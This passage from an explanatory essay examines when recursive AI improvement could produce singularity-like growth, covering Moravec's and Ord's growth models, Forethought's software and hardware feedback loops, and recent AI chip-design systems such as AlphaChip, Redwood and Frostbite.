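Such a model can reach infinite speed even if speed does not double in every round. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed that computers add to the world's knowledge in proportion to their speed, and asked how strongly their speed must depend on that knowledge for it to become infinite. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed by a constant factor, which leads to infinite speed in finite time. But he thought this assumption was too optimistic, since many inventions replace earlier ones instead of adding to their effect.

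He therefore weakened the assumption. Knowledge grows exponentially, without ever becoming infinite, if speed is proportional to knowledge, but it becomes infinite in a finite time if speed grows as the square of knowledge. Moravec (2003) showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that any power above 1 is enough. With an initial growth rate of 100% a year, compounded continuously, knowledge becomes infinite after one year for a power of 2, ten years for 1.1 and a century for 1.01.

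Whether a growth formula reaches infinity can matter very little before it gets there. If a quantity starts at 1 and its yearly growth rate equals its size raised to the power 1.01, it grows about 38,000-fold in ten years. Ordinary exponential growth from the same starting size and rate gives about 22,000-fold. Either would transform the world, and nobody could use noisy data to tell which was happening.

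Ord explains Moravec's condition in terms of successive generations of machines. If the first generation takes two years and the nth is n² times as fast, the generations take 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, they take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months and so on. These times still shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, reaching about 29 years after a million generations.

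This leads to Ord's main result. He calls the time it takes to go round the loop once the generation time, and he proves that growth becomes infinite in finite time only if two conditions both hold:

- The generation times shrink so quickly that their sum, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …, is finite.
- Capability would grow without limit if the loop went on for ever.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Suppose every round takes a year, and chips improve by a factor of 2 in the first round, 4 in the second, 16 in the third and 256 in the fourth. After four years they are over 32,000 times as good, and their doubling time is falling towards zero. But capability is still finite at every date, because only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Even a small fixed improvement in each round would make capability infinite in a finite time if the rounds shortened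 fast enough.

Many models of intelligence explosions treat improvement as continuous, as though each tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. Ord compares the real process, which happens in steps, to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to return, so the volume rises in steps. A continuous model works well for steps that short, but much less well when each step takes months or years.

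Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, which makes a literal singularity unlikely. Progress could still be extremely fast. In the next table, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, until the doubling time reaches a minimum.

| Shortest possible round | Doublings in ten years | Gain in ten years |
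|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5 | 32 times |
| 1 year | 9 | 512 times |
| 6 months | 16 | 65,536 times |
| 3 months | 29 | over 500 million times |
| No minimum | infinitely many by year 4 | infinite |

Only the bottom row contains a mathematical singularity. But a 65,000-fold gain in a decade would be about 2,000 times the gain from a decade of Moore's law, and the gain with three-month rounds would exceed the maximum improvement that Landauer's limit allows for conventional chips. Ord thinks growth of this kind is plausible. It would accelerate while the rounds were getting shorter, continue at a faster exponential rate once they stopped shortening, and level off as it approached a limit.

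A period of accelerating growth would not prove that a singularity was coming. If some measure of AI rose 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third and so on, it would be about 310 times as high after a year, but it would never become infinite. Vinge's event horizon doesn't require anything to become infinite, so a minimum generation time doesn't rule it out.

### How long a round takes in chips

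The crucial number for chips is therefore the shortest time in which one improvement can contribute to the next. In Ord's examples of AI feedback loops, this time ranges from seconds for an AI that rewrites the program around it, to months for a better way to train models, to decades for a successor to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses 13.5-nanometre light to print today's most advanced chips.

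A new chip design for an existing manufacturing process falls somewhere in between. A typical design takes years of work and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Forethought estimates that it then takes many months to bring new technology into the factories and make a stock of chips.

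AI could shorten design work far more easily than building and testing. Suppose a new kind of lithography takes 20 years, of which 15 go into analysis, design and waiting for decisions, and five into building light sources, mirrors and test machines and running wafers through them. Even infinitely fast researchers would still need those last five years, though they might shorten them somewhat by planning better experiments or running many at once. An experiment that builds on another can't start until the first one finishes. A five-year round could still be a great improvement on today's pace, but it couldn't produce the runaway growth in Solomonoff's model.

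A better chip also takes time to add much computing power after production begins. In the earlier example, the world has 10 million AI chips and factories add 2 million a year. If a new design is twice as fast, a year's production equals 4 million of the old chips, so total computing power rises by 40%. A software improvement, in contrast, can take effect on every chip as soon as a company installs it.

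Forethought expects companies to start with the feedback loops that have the shortest delays, then turn to chip designs that don't require refitting a factory, and later to new manufacturing processes. Transistor density depends mostly on those processes, so AI might raise price-performance for years before it did much to revive Moore's law.

### Better chips and more chips

AI could increase the supply of computation by improving chips or by making more of them. In Forethought's chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In its chip-production loop, AI and robots mine the materials and build and run the factories. The table compares both with the software loop. The percentages are Forethought's very rough estimates of the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation.

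| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make chips | 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% |

The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate, because copying something doesn't get harder the way inventing does. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, and if they also improve the robots at all, output more than doubles. Scarce materials could limit this growth, although Forethought notes that innovation has so far more than made up for scarcity. Forethought estimates a 90% chance of acceleration with all three loops running.

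Even if growth accelerates, so that each doubling takes less time than the last, the first doubling could take years. New chip factories now take two to four years to build. An automated industry that doubled in size every four years would take 40 years to grow 1,000-fold, while one that doubled every year would take ten. This growth would not require better chips, so the industry could keep expanding with 2-nanometre transistors until it ran short of energy.

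The gains from the two hardware loops also multiply. If the number of chips and the speed of each chip both double every four years, total computation doubles every two. Moravec's squared case combines both kinds of growth, assuming that the number of computers and the power of each grow in proportion to knowledge. In his equations, the two together produce a singularity, though neither would alone.

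Forethought expects AI to take over chip research later than software research. AI companies can record their own engineers' work and train models on it, but much knowledge about chips passes from master to apprentice at other companies. Chip research also involves more varied tasks, and many of its experiments are physical, so a computer can't instantly check whether an idea worked. Chip production would come last, since it requires advanced robots.

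In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves about 1,000-fold very quickly and then slows down, leaving further progress to the hardware loops. The end of Moore's law would matter a great deal at that point, but there would also be 1,000 times as much AI labour per chip to work on the problem. Chip research would no longer be limited to the growth that Bloom and colleagues described, with the number of researchers taking a decade to double.

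### AI as a chip designer

Vinge's warning sign was that hardware progress would level off because nobody could automate hardware design, and AI has begun to do some of that work. The best-known example is Google's AlphaChip, which arranges the large blocks of a chip, such as its memories, on the silicon. A good arrangement needs less wire, which saves energy and time. AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, repeatedly placing blocks and receiving a score for each finished layout.

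In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) call AlphaChip's layouts superhuman and say that Alphabet has used the method in chips across the company. Sequoia Capital says it helped design four generations of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and cut the time needed for layout from months to hours. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own products.

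Other specialists dispute that AlphaChip beats older methods. *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) compared two outside evaluations and concluded that AlphaChip did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting those that make the layout worse. Markov also complained that Google had withheld most of the inputs and some of the steps needed to reproduce its results. A separate group, Chang and colleagues, could not reproduce them, and an expert who had reviewed the original paper for *Nature* retracted his commentary on it, as DatacenterDynamics reports in *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*. *Nature* investigated and in 2024 published an addendum rather than a retraction.

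Goldie and colleagues reply that the failed replication didn't run their method as described. It skipped the initial training on other chips, so the system couldn't learn from experience. It also used a twentieth as many of the processes that gather experience and half as many GPUs, and stopped training too early. These are serious differences for a method that is supposed to improve with practice. They add that Markov did not disclose that he had co-authored one of the papers he analysed. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, so both sides have a stake in the dispute.

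Results on public test cases could settle much of the dispute, but when Communications of the ACM asked Google and DeepMind for them, the companies did not provide any. Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that it works well enough for real products, but much weaker evidence that it outperforms the best alternative. The dispute also matters less for the pace of hardware progress than its bitterness suggests. If arranging the blocks takes three months of a two-year design project, doing it instantly shortens the project by an eighth.

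In 2025, AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write and test programs, proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. The change was small, but engineers had already optimised that circuit heavily.

Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to use AI to improve the hardware that AI runs on. In November 2026 the company released a variant of the language model behind its chip-design platform. According to Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*, the variant scored 80.5% on a test of programming tasks, slightly ahead of an American open model with nearly eight times as many parameters. Programming skill is relevant because chip designers describe circuits in code, but the score doesn't measure the quality of any chip.

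In August 2026 the startup Architect Labs announced Redwood, an AI chip for robots and drones. Two people wrote the specification, and an AI system went beyond arranging blocks to produce and check the complete design in under two weeks. 华尔街见闻's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！* reports that the system can usually regenerate and recheck the design within 48 hours of a change to the specification. AI models running on Redwood also found improvements to the chip's timing and software, which is a small instance of the chip-technology loop.

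So far Redwood runs only on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can rewire after manufacture. From measurements on the FPGA, Architect Labs projects that a version made on Samsung's 8-nanometre process would do 3.4 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, which uses the same process. GPUs would take almost five years to improve that much at the rate they improved up to 2023. But Redwood is a specialised chip, and the gain from specialising is another that designers can't keep repeating.

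In November another startup reported that AI agents had designed a new processor architecture, Frostbite, from scratch. In simulations it delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of an in-order core, a simple processor that carries out instructions strictly in sequence (Downing, 2026, *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*). People chose 25 test programs, and the agents could use ten of them to tune their designs (TechSpot, 2026, *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient*). On the other 15, the advantage fell to 3.83 times. So the agents had partly fitted the design to the ten programs, but most of the gain carried over to the rest.

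Making chips cheaper to design could matter as much as designing better ones. IBS estimates that designing a 5-nanometre chip costs $542 million. If AI cut that by 90%, a company that makes a million chips would save almost $490 on each, and many more buyers could afford hardware built for their own programs. Nvidia would benefit less because it spreads the cost of each design over far more chips.

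None of these projects changes how a factory makes chips, which limits how far they can shorten a round. Suppose design takes two years and manufacturing takes six months. Cutting design to two weeks would shorten the round from 30 months to about six and a half, making it nearly five times as fast. Cutting design further, to a single day, would shorten the remaining time by less than a tenth.
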